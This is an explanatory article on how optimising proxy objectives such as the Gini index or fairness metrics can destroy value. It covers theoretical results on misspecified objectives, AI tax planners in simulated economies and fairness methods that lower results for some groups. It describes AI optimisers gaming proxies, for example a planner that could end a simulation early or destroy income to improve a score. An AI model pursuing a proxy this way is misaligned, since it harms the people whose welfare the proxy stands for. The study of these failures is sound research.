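Both of Neth's conditions allow value to have a lower limit, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against each other. Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can occur without it. In the country that starts at (2, 5, 5, 5), a state with no output could have the other three attributes at about 5.8, for a total of 17.3. The starting value is 17, so the condition narrowly fails for output, and by the same arithmetic for health and freedom. The system that maximises equality alone still lowers the country's value to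 10. The condition does hold for a country that starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), where value is 20.

A country in a bad enough state can still gain from this system. For example, if all four attributes start at 2, value rises from 8 to 10. Neth thinks the actual world is at least somewhat balanced and that there is some reason for the way things are. This is similar to the argument of Amodei and colleagues about the status quo.

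Neth also uses the model to work out how much it would be worth paying to avoid a proxy. He defines ideal proxy loss as the gap between the highest possible value and the value that the proxy leads to, which for the equality system is 20 − 10 = 10. The government should therefore pay to discover and measure what really matters if doing so would cost less than 10. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the value of the status quo and the value that the proxy leads to, which is 17 − 10 = 7. These figures describe the end point of optimisation, and Theorem 1 does not establish how long it takes to get there.

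### Naming every attribute and getting the weights wrong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies are to hold the missing attributes fixed or to keep updating the proxy. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that putting every attribute into the objective can still fail. They assume that training has produced an objective that goes up with every attribute people value, and with nothing else. The objective may still trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. For example, if people value a state at 2a + b, the system's objective might be a + 2b. Cross and colleagues call such an objective a trade-off proxy.

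Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the attributes have upper and lower limits. It concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. As optimisation becomes more powerful, some trade-off proxy will reduce value to a given level or below if and only if the frontier includes a state whose value is at or below that level.

In the country with four attributes, the state with equality at 10 and everything else at 0 is on the frontier, because any increase in output, health or freedom would require less equality. So there is an objective that rewards all four attributes and still leads there, such as equality plus a fortieth of the sum of the squares of the other three. Simple weights can also do harm. If the system counts equality twice as heavily as each of the others, the total ends at 18.9, which is better than the start. With a weight of 4 the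 total is 16.1, and with a weight of 10 it is 12.8.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its objective increases with both. For some objectives of this kind, the best plan is to serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though the owners might expect a compromise.

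Including every attribute in the proxy protects against pure waste, because a powerful optimiser will end on the frontier. Among the measures for the five incomes, the transfer leaves both total income and equality higher than destruction does, so a system using any proxy that trades off those two attributes would choose the transfer over destruction. With enough weight on equality, though, the system would still choose flattening.

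### Whether bad proxies are likely

Cross and colleagues also considered objectives that match people's values in almost every state. In one example, two trains approach a junction, and a system sets a switch for each. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The system's objective has the same values for the first three outcomes but gives the crash 1.0, so the system picks the crash.

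In the model of a continuous world, a stricter test of whether an objective agrees with human values doesn't remove the problem. No matter how rarely the test lets them differ by more than a small tolerance, some objective passes and still leads to the worst outcome. The proof constructs such an objective by adding a thin spike to the human values at the worst state.

Cross and colleagues caution that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the objective with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural objectives that pass a strict test would be well aligned with people's values. Calculating the danger would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce, which their model doesn't include. They still see the results as a reason to develop systems that optimise less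 hard, such as quantilisers.

Marklund and colleagues come closer to addressing likelihood, because they treat the designer's true preferences as random. A system that acts without knowledge of the world or of what the designer wants is useless but mostly harmless, because serious damage takes skill. They compare this with a highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary objective, which can do far more harm. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the outcomes of these two systems.

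Marklund and colleagues then asked how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to keep a capable system above the threshold on average. They found that it must contain at least D/p bits, where D grows with the gap between the threshold and what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. A small p makes the requirement enormous, because the objective has to identify many safe outcomes in case most are unattainable. For a system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

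The calculation assumes that knowing how desirable one outcome is tells us nothing about any other. This describes human preferences poorly, since anyone who knows that people dislike one famine can guess what they think of the next. Marklund and colleagues considered a version in which similar outcomes share the same value. They argued that the requirement would probably remain very large, but left other forms of generalisation to later work. They also proved that optimising even a poor proxy can be useful if the optimisation is limited, just as the first few units of equality were useful in the country with four attributes.

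### Where the models fit the inequality case badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies and the trade-off proxies of Cross and colleagues all rise with each attribute they include. The Gini index does not when the attributes are people's incomes, even with its sign reversed so that less inequality means a higher score. The formula includes all five incomes, but a gain for the richest person lowers the score. When the system burns that person's money, the loss itself raises the score, rather than freeing resources to spend on a target. No proxy in either model can rise this way.

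Treating equality as a separate attribute, as in the country with four attributes, avoids this difficulty but creates others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of any attribute uses more resources, but burning money increases equality and requires almost no resources. The index also reaches its maximum once all incomes are equal. The system then cannot use the freed resources to increase equality, so the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works and the missing attributes need not fall to their lower bounds.

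The hospital budget fits the model much better than levelling down does, because cutting it frees money for transfers. Theorem 1 explains why a system would keep cutting hospitals, courts or schools to pay for lower inequality. Levelling down has a different cause. Even if the government protected every public service from cuts, the system could still lower the index by destroying the top income.

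## Tax planners in simulated economies

A system that controls only tax rates and must pay all the revenue back to the population cannot destroy anyone's money, but it can still make everyone poorer, because people who keep less of what they earn may work less.

### Two workers and a flat tax

Suppose a country has two people, one who earns 1 per hour and one who earns 3. Each person's hours are proportional to their after-tax wage. Without a tax, the first works 1 hour and earns 1, while the second works 3 hours and earns 9. Now suppose the government takes a fraction t of all income and splits the revenue equally between them.

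The tax cuts both people's hours by a fraction t, so they earn 1 − t and 9(1 − t) before tax, for a total of 10(1 − t). Each pays a fraction t of their own earnings in tax and gets back half the revenue, which is 5t(1 − t). The poorer person ends up with (1 − t)(1 + 4t) and the richer with (1 − t)(9 − 4t). For two people, the Gini index is the gap between their incomes divided by twice their total income, which here is 0.4(1 − t).

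| Tax rate | Gini index | Total income | Poorer person | Richer person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 37.5% | 0.25 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.69 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 5 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

A planner whose only objective is a low index will push the tax as close to 100% as it can. At 99% the index is 0.004 and each person has about 0.05. (At exactly 100% nobody works, and the formula for the index divides zero by zero.)

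The first tax increases raise the poorer person's income, as the government presumably hoped. That income peaks when the tax reaches 37.5%, then falls because the total shrinks faster than the transfer's share of it grows. Above 75%, the poorer person has less than with no tax. The index falls in a straight line throughout, so it doesn't show either of these points.

All of this harm comes from how people respond to the tax. Economists measure that response by the elasticity of income, roughly the percentage by which income changes when the share people keep changes by 1%. In the example it is 1. If it were 0, people would work the same hours at any tax rate, and a 100% tax would leave both of them with 5, the best possible result for the poorer person. If it were 3, with the same starting incomes, the best tax for the poorer person would be only about 6%. The index is 0.4(1 − t) in all three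 cases, so the planner would choose a 100% tax each time.

Income also leaves out the free time people gain when they work less. The work rule in the example follows if the burden of working h hours is h²/2, in the same units as income. After subtracting that burden, the poorer person does best at a tax of about 44% and is worse off than at the start only above about 89%. Income alone therefore makes high taxes look somewhat worse here than they are, but a tax near 100% still leaves both people badly off.

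### The AI Economist

In the example, a formula fixes how people respond, but in the simulated economy of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), agents learn their responses. Four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of the year, and the revenue is shared equally among the agents at the end. The planner has data on prices and on what each agent owns, but not on anyone's skill.

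In two-level reinforcement learning, the agents learn how to benefit most from their work under the current taxes, and the planner learns which taxes score well once the agents have adapted. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. If taxes are very high early in training, agents may never learn that working can benefit them and may settle on doing nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes for 50 million steps, then with taxes for another billion. In the second phase, they raised the maximum rate gradually and kept the planner's choices random at first.

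They trained planners on two objectives. One was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and equality is

eq = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × G

for N agents and a Gini index of G. The fraction makes equality exactly 0 when one agent owns everything, whatever the number of agents. The country with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 has an equality of 1 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 and a score of 0.5 × 200 = 100.

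Multiplied out for five people, this objective is a weighted sum of their incomes, with weights of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 from the poorest to the richest. The transfer scores 150 and flattening scores 40, so the objective avoids the worst mistake of the plain index. But destruction scores 100, the same as doing nothing, because the top income has no weight. A planner with this objective gains and loses nothing by destroying the richest person's money, though it can't do so in the simulation because no tax money leaves the economy. For two people the weights are 2 and 0, so the score is twice the poorer person's income, and this planner would stop at a tax of 37.5% in the example above.

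The product does not account for effort. Two economies whose agents end with the same coins get the same score, even if the agents in one worked twice as hard. The other objective is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, which rise with coins at a diminishing rate and fall with labour. Each agent's weight is proportional to the inverse of its income, so poorer agents count for more. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although a standard utilitarian would weight everyone equally.

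### How the agents responded

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal rates, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity. In a simple economy where 100 agents each make one decision and the formula's assumptions hold, the planner learned nearly the same rates the formula gives.

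In the economy with trading and building, having no taxes always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality. Nobody had programmed in that trade-off. The learned taxes raised equality times productivity by more than 12% over the Saez tax with four agents, and by 8.6% with ten. The gains in the weighted sum of utilities were more than 8% and 2%, respectively.

The comparison with the Saez tax was fair because Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity that worked best in each scenario. The formula gave better results with a value of about 3 than with the value of about 0.87 estimated by a standard regression on data from the simulation. The preprint of the same paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) had used elasticities estimated from the simulation and reported a gain of 16% over the Saez tax. In the preprint, the learned taxes increased equality by 47% and reduced productivity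 by 11% compared with no taxes.

In the four-agent economy, the learned tax rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. High earners learned to exploit this by earning a great deal one year and little the next, which put more of their income in the low-rate brackets than steady earnings would have. Zheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour under the Saez tax, but not under the US federal rates, which rise with income. This was avoidance rather than evasion, because the agents could not hide their income. The planner lost more revenue as the shifting increased, though it still collected more than the alternatives.

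Trade produced a more worrying response. As the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rose, the two least skilled agents earned less, although neither ever earned enough to pay that rate. The most skilled agent, who was in that bracket, bought less wood and stone when the rate rose. Prices and sales fell, so the two least skilled agents, who lived by gathering and selling, lost income. Whether they ended up poorer overall would also depend on how much of the extra tax revenue they received.

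The two-person example can't produce this effect, because neither person's work affects the other's wage. The Saez analysis also assumes that people respond independently, and Zheng and colleagues think this assumption is a main reason it did worse in their economy. A real government forecasting who will lose from a tax therefore needs to consider people who don't pay it as well as those who do.

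### How far the results reach

Zheng and colleagues write that their results are not ready for use as real-world policy. The simulated economy is small and not grounded in real data, its agents are rational and have simple goals, and real people face many more choices and costs. The learned tax schedules are also hard to explain. The planner's best taxes varied with the map and with which agents had access to resources, and Zheng and colleagues say the environments are too complex to explain intuitively why. They also worry that somebody could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system's output.

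The simulation also lacks most of the things that a tax system could damage. It has no hospitals, courts or schools, all revenue goes back to agents as cash, and no agent can emigrate. Because the planner can't harm institutions that aren't in the model, a good result there is no evidence that the same objective would be safe in a country that has them.

The 2020 preprint included a test with people. Groups of four played a simplified version of the game for real money under different tax systems, including one of the learned schedules. The researchers removed trading because they found no interface for it that people could use well enough. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to the poor. The players behaved differently from the simulated agents, and some blocked others from resources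 or trapped them in corners.

The researchers dropped every round in which the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, 14 of 125 in total, because some players had lost their connection or never moved. But a bad tax would also cause low output, so the rule could have removed some of the harm that the experiment was meant to detect.

### Planners that target inequality alone

Neither of the two objectives was equality by itself, but in the preprint Zheng and colleagues also tried something close, a fixed rule that divided all income equally among the agents. It produced almost perfect equality and very low productivity, as the two-person example would predict. They report this in two footnotes and omit the detailed results because the rule did so badly on their combined measures. The test shows what full equalisation did in that economy, but not whether a learning planner would have arrived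 at it.

In *TaxAI*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained planners only to minimise inequality. Their simulator has up to 10,000 households that work, save and consume, with starting wealth based on US survey data. The government sets taxes on income and wealth and decides how much to spend. In the inequality task, its reward each year is the negative of the product of the Gini indices for income and wealth. A learning method that Mi and colleagues designed for the simulator achieved the lowest wealth inequality in this task.

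The formula for that reward has two weak points. The product is 0 whenever either index is 0, so a planner could get a perfect score by making incomes equal and leaving all the wealth with one household. And because every year with some inequality lowers the total, a planner could gain by ending the economy early, for example by letting output fall below consumption and public spending, which stops the simulation. The planners don't seem to have ended economies early, since Mi and colleagues report that economies under the optimised taxes could last for the full 300 years.

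Their results for a different task, maximising welfare, show what an inequality index can miss. Of the nine approaches they compared, the baseline with no taxes had the lowest Gini index for income, 0.39, but its economy stopped after one year. The approach with the highest welfare had an income index of 0.50, and its economy lasted nearly 293 years on average. A government choosing by income inequality alone would have picked the baseline. This is weak evidence about free markets, because households in the baseline worked and saved at random. The baseline also had the most unequal wealth, so it would not have ranked first on the product of the income and wealth indices.

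Mi and colleagues also trained planners to maximise economic growth alone. One learning method reached high output but lowered welfare. In testing, the richest tenth of households consumed about 190 times as much as the poorer half, and the middle group worked about three times as much as the rich. Average yearly utility was 8.7 for the rich and about −25 for everyone else.

### Planners built on language models

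More recent planners use language models, which can propose a tax schedule without separate training for the task. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers. Each is a language model given a short biography, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and an earning ability drawn from US census data. The workers choose their weekly hours. After each simulated tax year, another copy of the model is given the history and adjusts the rates by up to 20 percentage points per bracket. All revenue is returned to the workers in equal shares.

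The planner reached up to 90% of the best welfare that the researchers thought attainable. Its performance depended heavily on its instructions. In one test, removing the instruction to stick with tax schedules that had worked reduced its score from about 85% of the optimum to 63%. The paper's abstract claims that the planner achieved higher welfare than the Saez tax, but its list of contributions claims only similar welfare.

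The objective is the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax. Utility depends on income after tax and on hours worked. Dividing by income is meant to favour the poor, but it also increases a worker's weight when they earn less. Suppose utility is the logarithm of income (a special case of the formula that Karten and colleagues use) and effort is ignored. For the same five incomes, doing nothing then scores 0.63, while a policy that leaves everyone earning only 8 scores 1.30, about twice as high.

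The 2022 version of *The AI Economist* rescales the weights so that they always add up to 1, which removes most of the problem. Under the same assumptions, flattening scores 2.08 and doing nothing scores 2.89. Destruction still scores very slightly higher, at 2.91, if the weights depend on incomes after the destruction. It takes a worked example to see that the earlier objective favours destruction and the rescaled one is roughly neutral, because both sound like sensible ways of caring about the poor.

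There is no sign that the language-model planner exploited this. Karten and colleagues report that incomes before tax and the total amount of work stayed stable, while income after tax shifted towards the lower brackets. A planner that searches harder, or that has more ways to reduce what people earn, might behave differently.

In one variant, Karten and colleagues tried to include something that money doesn't capture. Each worker decides whether it is satisfied with the tax system, and its utility falls by a fixed amount if it is not. The entrepreneur, for example, is satisfied when it keeps at least 65% of the next dollar it earns. This measure covers more of what people care about, but the satisfaction is a language model's guess about an invented person, and in this example it mostly concerns that person's own tax bill. In another variant, the workers vote each year on whether to replace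 the planner.

*TaxAgent* (2025) describes another planner built on a language model, which produced the most favourable social outcome of four tax systems, including the Saez tax. How informative such a ranking is depends on how the outcome is measured.

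## Fairness rules in machine learning that are met by lowering results

The tax planners ran only in simulated economies, but banks, employers and hospitals already use classifiers to make decisions about real people. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk" of cancer. Classifiers often work better for some groups than for others, and researchers have proposed many rules to correct this. Most of these rules limit the gap between groups without setting a standard for either group's results, so a developer can satisfy them in the same wasteful ways that lower a Gini index.

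### Two rules and a screening example

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. A bank that lends to 60% of the men who apply must also lend to 60% of the women, whatever their chances of repaying.

Equal opportunity requires a classifier to have the same true-positive rate in each group. This rate is the share of people in the positive category, such as patients who have cancer, whom the classifier correctly identifies. Equalised odds is a stricter rule that also requires each group to have the same rate of false alarms among people outside that category.

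Suppose a hospital screens two groups that each contain 100 patients with cancer. Its classifier detects 90 in the first group and 70 in the second. The hospital could close the gap in at least three ways.

| Change | Detected, first group | Detected, second group | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Lower the first group | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Meet in the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
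| Raise the second group | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |

If a classifier detects cancer in 90 of the 100 patients who have it in one group and 70 of 100 in another, there are three ways to equalise the rates. Detecting 80 in each group is a trade-off, in which ten patients lose and ten others gain. Lowering the first group to 70 is levelling down, because 20 more patients go undetected and nobody benefits. Raising the second group to 90 finds 20 more cancers. All three get a perfect score for equal opportunity, as do a classifier that detects nobody and one that calls every patient high risk, healthy or not.

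Demographic parity has the same weakness. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that a classifier can satisfy it by saying yes to everyone, to no one, or to any share in between, as long as the share is equal. (This is the computer scientist Chris Russell, not Stuart Russell.)

### Why lowering detection can be cheap

Developers usually look for the most accurate classifier whose gap is small enough, rather than minimising the gap alone. This may still lead them to a classifier that detects nobody. If fewer than 1% of people have the disease, a classifier that tells everybody they are healthy is more than 99% accurate, and its gap is 0.

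A fairness rule can reduce detection even in a useful classifier. Classifiers typically attach a confidence level to each prediction, and changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that the most accurate way to close a gap in detection is therefore to change doubtful predictions in both groups, to positive in the group with lower detection and to negative in the other. They cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this strategy is optimal when the confidence levels are accurate.

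Suppose the hospital has already flagged the doubtful cases in the second group, and the next most likely patients each have a 10% chance of cancer. Flagging 110 of them would find 11 more cancers and cause 99 false alarms, for a net loss of 88 correct predictions. In the first group, some flagged patients have only a 55% chance of cancer. Removing the flag from 20 of them would miss 11 cancers and avoid 9 false alarms, for a net loss of 2. Either change narrows the gap between the groups by 11 points, but missing cancers in the first group reduces accuracy far less than finding more in the second.

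Accuracy does not account for the severity of an error, so a missed cancer and a false alarm count as one error each. For patients, a false alarm means an unnecessary scan, while a missed cancer may mean death. The fairness rule gives the developer a reason to miss more cancers.

### Tests on real data

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the quick-start code for Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. They enforced three rules in turn, covering positive decisions, true positives and true negatives. Each time, the toolkit closed the gap between groups by raising the rate for one and lowering it for the other. A test of IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, had a similar result.

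These tests are weaker evidence of levelling down than they may appear, because one group gained. The other group's loss was wasteful only if the first group could have gained without it, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not show whether it could. They also found that such losses are hard to notice because the usual reports combine the two groups' rates into a single gap.

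Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found clearer cases. They trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise attributes such as glasses or a smile. One group was the people whom annotators had labelled male, and the other was everyone else. The table gives true-positive rates, averaged over 13 attributes, before and after applying each of five existing fairness methods.

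| Method | Gap (points) | Higher-rate group (%) | Lower-rate group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 12.5 → 3.8 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 |
| FairMixup (blended images) | 8.0 → 3.6 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 |
| Synthetic images | 12.5 → 9.1 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 |
| Reweighted training data | 15.2 → 7.7 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 |
| Domain-independent training | 15.2 → 9.6 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.0 |

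The penalty cut the gap by more than two thirds, but the classifiers recognised fewer attributes in both groups. FairMixup reduced recognition even more. A developer who saw only the first column would probably have chosen one of these two methods.

Reweighting raised the lower detection rate, and domain-independent training raised both rates. But all seven methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested, including two not in the table, lowered accuracy in the group where it was already lower. A classifier can recognise more smiles by guessing "smiling" more often, which would explain how detection rose while accuracy fell.

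Their explanation starts by dividing the error in each group into three parts: noise in the labels (N), bias from a model too simple to fit the data (B), and variance (V), the extra error on images the model hasn't seen. The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

|N₁ + B₁ + V₁ − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

A large image classifier fits its training images almost perfectly, so its bias (B) is close to 0. Noise (N) is also about 0, since these datasets usually keep one label per image and treat it as correct. That leaves only the difference in variance between the two groups, |V₁ − V₂|. A rule that compares errors on the training images therefore has almost nothing to correct, although a large gap may appear on new images. Zietlow and colleagues think many methods reduce that gap by making the classifier worse in general, which lowers performance more for the group that was doing better.

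The two papers share an author, Chris Russell, and recognising celebrities' smiles is a very different task from screening for cancer. But *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found the same pattern elsewhere when it tested threshold optimisation, which sets a different cut-off score for each group. The method met its fairness constraint, equalised odds, but every subgroup did worse. In one comparison, performance fell by 5.7 percentage points for the population as a whole and by 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate. Those rates have to be attainable for the group that the model classifies least accurately, so the other groups' results have to be lowered to match.

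Levelling down has also occurred in a large commercial system. A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in who sees the advertisements it delivers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's changes did this but also raised the cost to advertisers. As a result, fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement had no rule against a fall in total views, though earlier simulations had suggested that such a rule was necessary to prevent levelling down.

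### When a stricter rule helps nobody

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied how gradually tightening a fairness rule affects people's welfare. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision, such as a loan. They used support vector machines, which draw a boundary between people who get a yes and people who get a no. The rule limits how strongly group membership can be associated with a person's position relative to the boundary.

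As the limit tightens, the boundary moves, but a person's decision changes only when the boundary moves past them. Until then, the classifier looks fairer, but everyone gets the same decision as before, so the number of mistakes stays the same. Its training loss still rises, because the loss also depends on how far people are from the boundary.

Tightening a fairness rule sometimes changes one person's decision from yes to no without changing anyone else's from no to yes. That person's group is worse off and the other group gains nothing. Hu and Chen find that this happens when the tighter rule either corrects a mistaken yes or turns a correct yes into a mistaken no. If several such changes happen in a row and affect people from both groups, both groups end up worse off. Suppose a bank accepts 60 applicants from one group and 40 from another, and a stricter rule changes this to 45 and 35.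 The gap halves, but 20 fewer people get loans.

In the Adult data, men's welfare and women's welfare each rose and fell as the rule tightened. Hu and Chen concluded that always preferring the fairer classifier violates the Pareto principle, because it can mean choosing an outcome that is worse for everyone. They proved that such cases exist but did not show that they are typical. They also counted every positive decision as a benefit when measuring welfare, which is doubtful for loans.

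### Minimum rates and no-harm conditions

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap between groups with a minimum for each group. Suppose the hospital requires at least 85 detections per 100 patients in each group. A classifier that detects 90 in the first group and 70 in the second fails, as does one that detects 70 in both, while one that detects 90 in both passes. Lowering detections in the first group no longer helps the classifier meet the rule.

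They tried this on the Adult data by raising the minimum share of positive decisions. The share for women rose until it matched the share for men, and then both rose together. Their toolkit tests had left open whether parity was possible without lowering the rate for men, and at least on this dataset it was. This approach reduced overall accuracy more than the standard method did. They reported results only for the training data because noise would have made results on new data harder to interpret.

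If the hospital sets a minimum of 65 detections in each group, a classifier with 90 in the first group and 70 in the second passes, but so does one with 70 in both, so the rule doesn't protect the first group's extra 20 detections. A classifier can also reach any minimum detection rate by labelling everyone high risk. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a classifier by its accuracy in the group where accuracy is lowest.

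The paper's own method tries to raise the lowest accuracy of any group. It creates new training images by blending features of similar real images, and an adaptive version repeatedly checks which group is doing worst and adds images for it. With two groups, the adaptive version raised the lowest accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.4%, and the gap in detection widened from 12.5 to 14.3 points. With four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the attribute in question, it raised the lowest accuracy much more, from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

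Recent work adds the condition that no group should be made worse off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) evaluates classifiers partly by whether any group has a higher error rate than under the original system. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal expected benefit across groups with a baseline for each group.

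In the screening example, a no-harm condition would keep detection in the first group at 90 or above. If the data allow at most 80 detections in the second group, the hospital can't meet both that condition and equal opportunity. It would have to accept a gap of 10 or improve the system, for instance by collecting more data on the second group. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour spending money on such improvements and on the follow-up scans that extra false alarms would require.

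Levelling down may not always be wrong. When a lawsuit tried to block same-sex marriage in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was resolved. Some gay and lesbian residents welcomed this as a temporary step towards equal rights. A developer might similarly make a product worse for a company's main customers to force the company to fix it for everyone. But most levelling down in classifiers is unintentional and hard to see, so it doesn't put pressure on anyone.

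### Loans that do harm later

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank whose borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, so a loan can hurt the borrower. They asked how fairness rules would change a disadvantaged group's average score after one round of lending.

In a small example of their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan helps the borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it expects to profit only if that chance is above 80%. The disadvantaged group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The other group has 1,000 people, of whom 800 have a 90% chance and 200 have a 50% chance.

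| Lending rule | Loans in the disadvantaged group | Average change in its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +7 |
| Highest profit with demographic parity | 80 | −2 |
| Highest profit with equal opportunity | 85 | −3.2 |
| Largest rise in the group's scores | 40 | +8 |

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The bank won't give up its 800 profitable loans in the larger group, so it meets the rule by lending to 80% of the smaller, disadvantaged group, including 40 people who are as likely to default as to repay. The disadvantaged group ends up with lower credit scores.

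Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can raise the group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The bank is more likely to lend too much when the disadvantaged group is small, because overlending to it then loses the bank little. Equal opportunity can also lead the bank to lend less to the group than it would if it sought only profit. In their model, seeking only profit never lowered the average score, as long as the bank needed a higher chance of repayment to benefit from a loan than the borrower did. But fairness rules help in more cases if the bank underestimates how likely the group is to repay.

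The last row of the table is close to their alternative, which maximises the group's score directly while limiting the bank's loss of profit. It leaves a 40-point gap in lending rates and would fail demographic parity badly. The alternative also requires a reliable prediction of how each loan will affect the borrower. The model is simple and assumes that a refused applicant's score doesn't change and that lending happens only once.

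Later researchers designed classifiers that account for delayed effects. The one in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) keeps the probability of a solution with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user chooses. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods estimate the delayed effect from data on what happened after earlier decisions. A bank that has never lent to a certain kind of applicant won't have much of that data.

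### Wrong labels and unequal lives

Much of the evidence for levelling down treats a fall in accuracy as a harm, which assumes that the labels in the data are correct. Some patient-triage systems have used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness. People with poor access to doctors cost less, so the data make them look healthier than they are.

Suppose the second group in the screening example has another 30 patients with undiagnosed cancer, whom the hospital's records list as healthy. If a fairness rule leads the classifier to flag them, its measured accuracy falls because its results differ from the records in 30 more cases. A study that relied on those records would count this as harm, although 30 sick people would get a scan. A loss of measured accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a loss of welfare where past decisions were unfair. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider demographic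 parity appropriate when historical data are probably prejudiced and there is no agreed truth to measure against. This does not justify a fall in detection from 90 to 70 if the 20 extra patients missed really do have cancer.

The consequences of a decision also matter more than the decision itself. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that classifications can determine the size of a fine, the length of a sentence or the terms of a loan. A lender could approve two groups for loans equally often but charge one twice as much interest, and still satisfy demographic parity.

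Most of the rules also cover one system at a time. According to *Fairness under Competition* (2025), making each of several competing classifiers fairer can make their combined result less fair. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of reliable applicants in one group, and always the same people, so 10% of them can't borrow from either lender. In a second group, each lender wrongly rejects 32% of reliable applicants, but independently, so again about 10% can't borrow from either. If both lenders cut the 32% to 10% to satisfy equal opportunity, only 1% of reliable applicants in the second group can't borrow from either, compared with 10% in the first. This creates a gap between the groups, although nobody is worse off than before.

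Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe argued more broadly in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) that equal treatment inside one system may leave inequality in society untouched. If the hospital's classifier detects 90% of cancers in both groups, it satisfies equal opportunity. But if pollution has made cancer twice as common in the second group, the classifier still misses twice as many people in that group, and those it does detect may not be able to afford treatment.

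## Improving the recorded figure without the result it stands for

A hospital that detects fewer cancers in one group really does close the gap between its two groups. The recorded gap can also close while the actual gap remains, as when the survey of the five-person country leaves someone out. This can happen in subtler ways in a tax system, because the index depends on what counts as income and the year in which it is counted.

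Suppose the person with an income of 100 owns a company, and the system stops taxing profits that companies keep. The owner now takes out 40 and leaves 60 in the company's account. The survey records incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40, so the Gini index falls from 0.40 to 0.23. Burning the 60 would produce the same figures, but here the owner still has the money.

If the owner takes out the 60 a year later, on top of the usual 100, the index rises to 0.49 that year. Measured over both years together, it is unchanged at 0.40. A government that judged the system only on the first year would record a success. The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* shifted income between years to save tax, and a planner with a deadline would have an incentive to encourage this.

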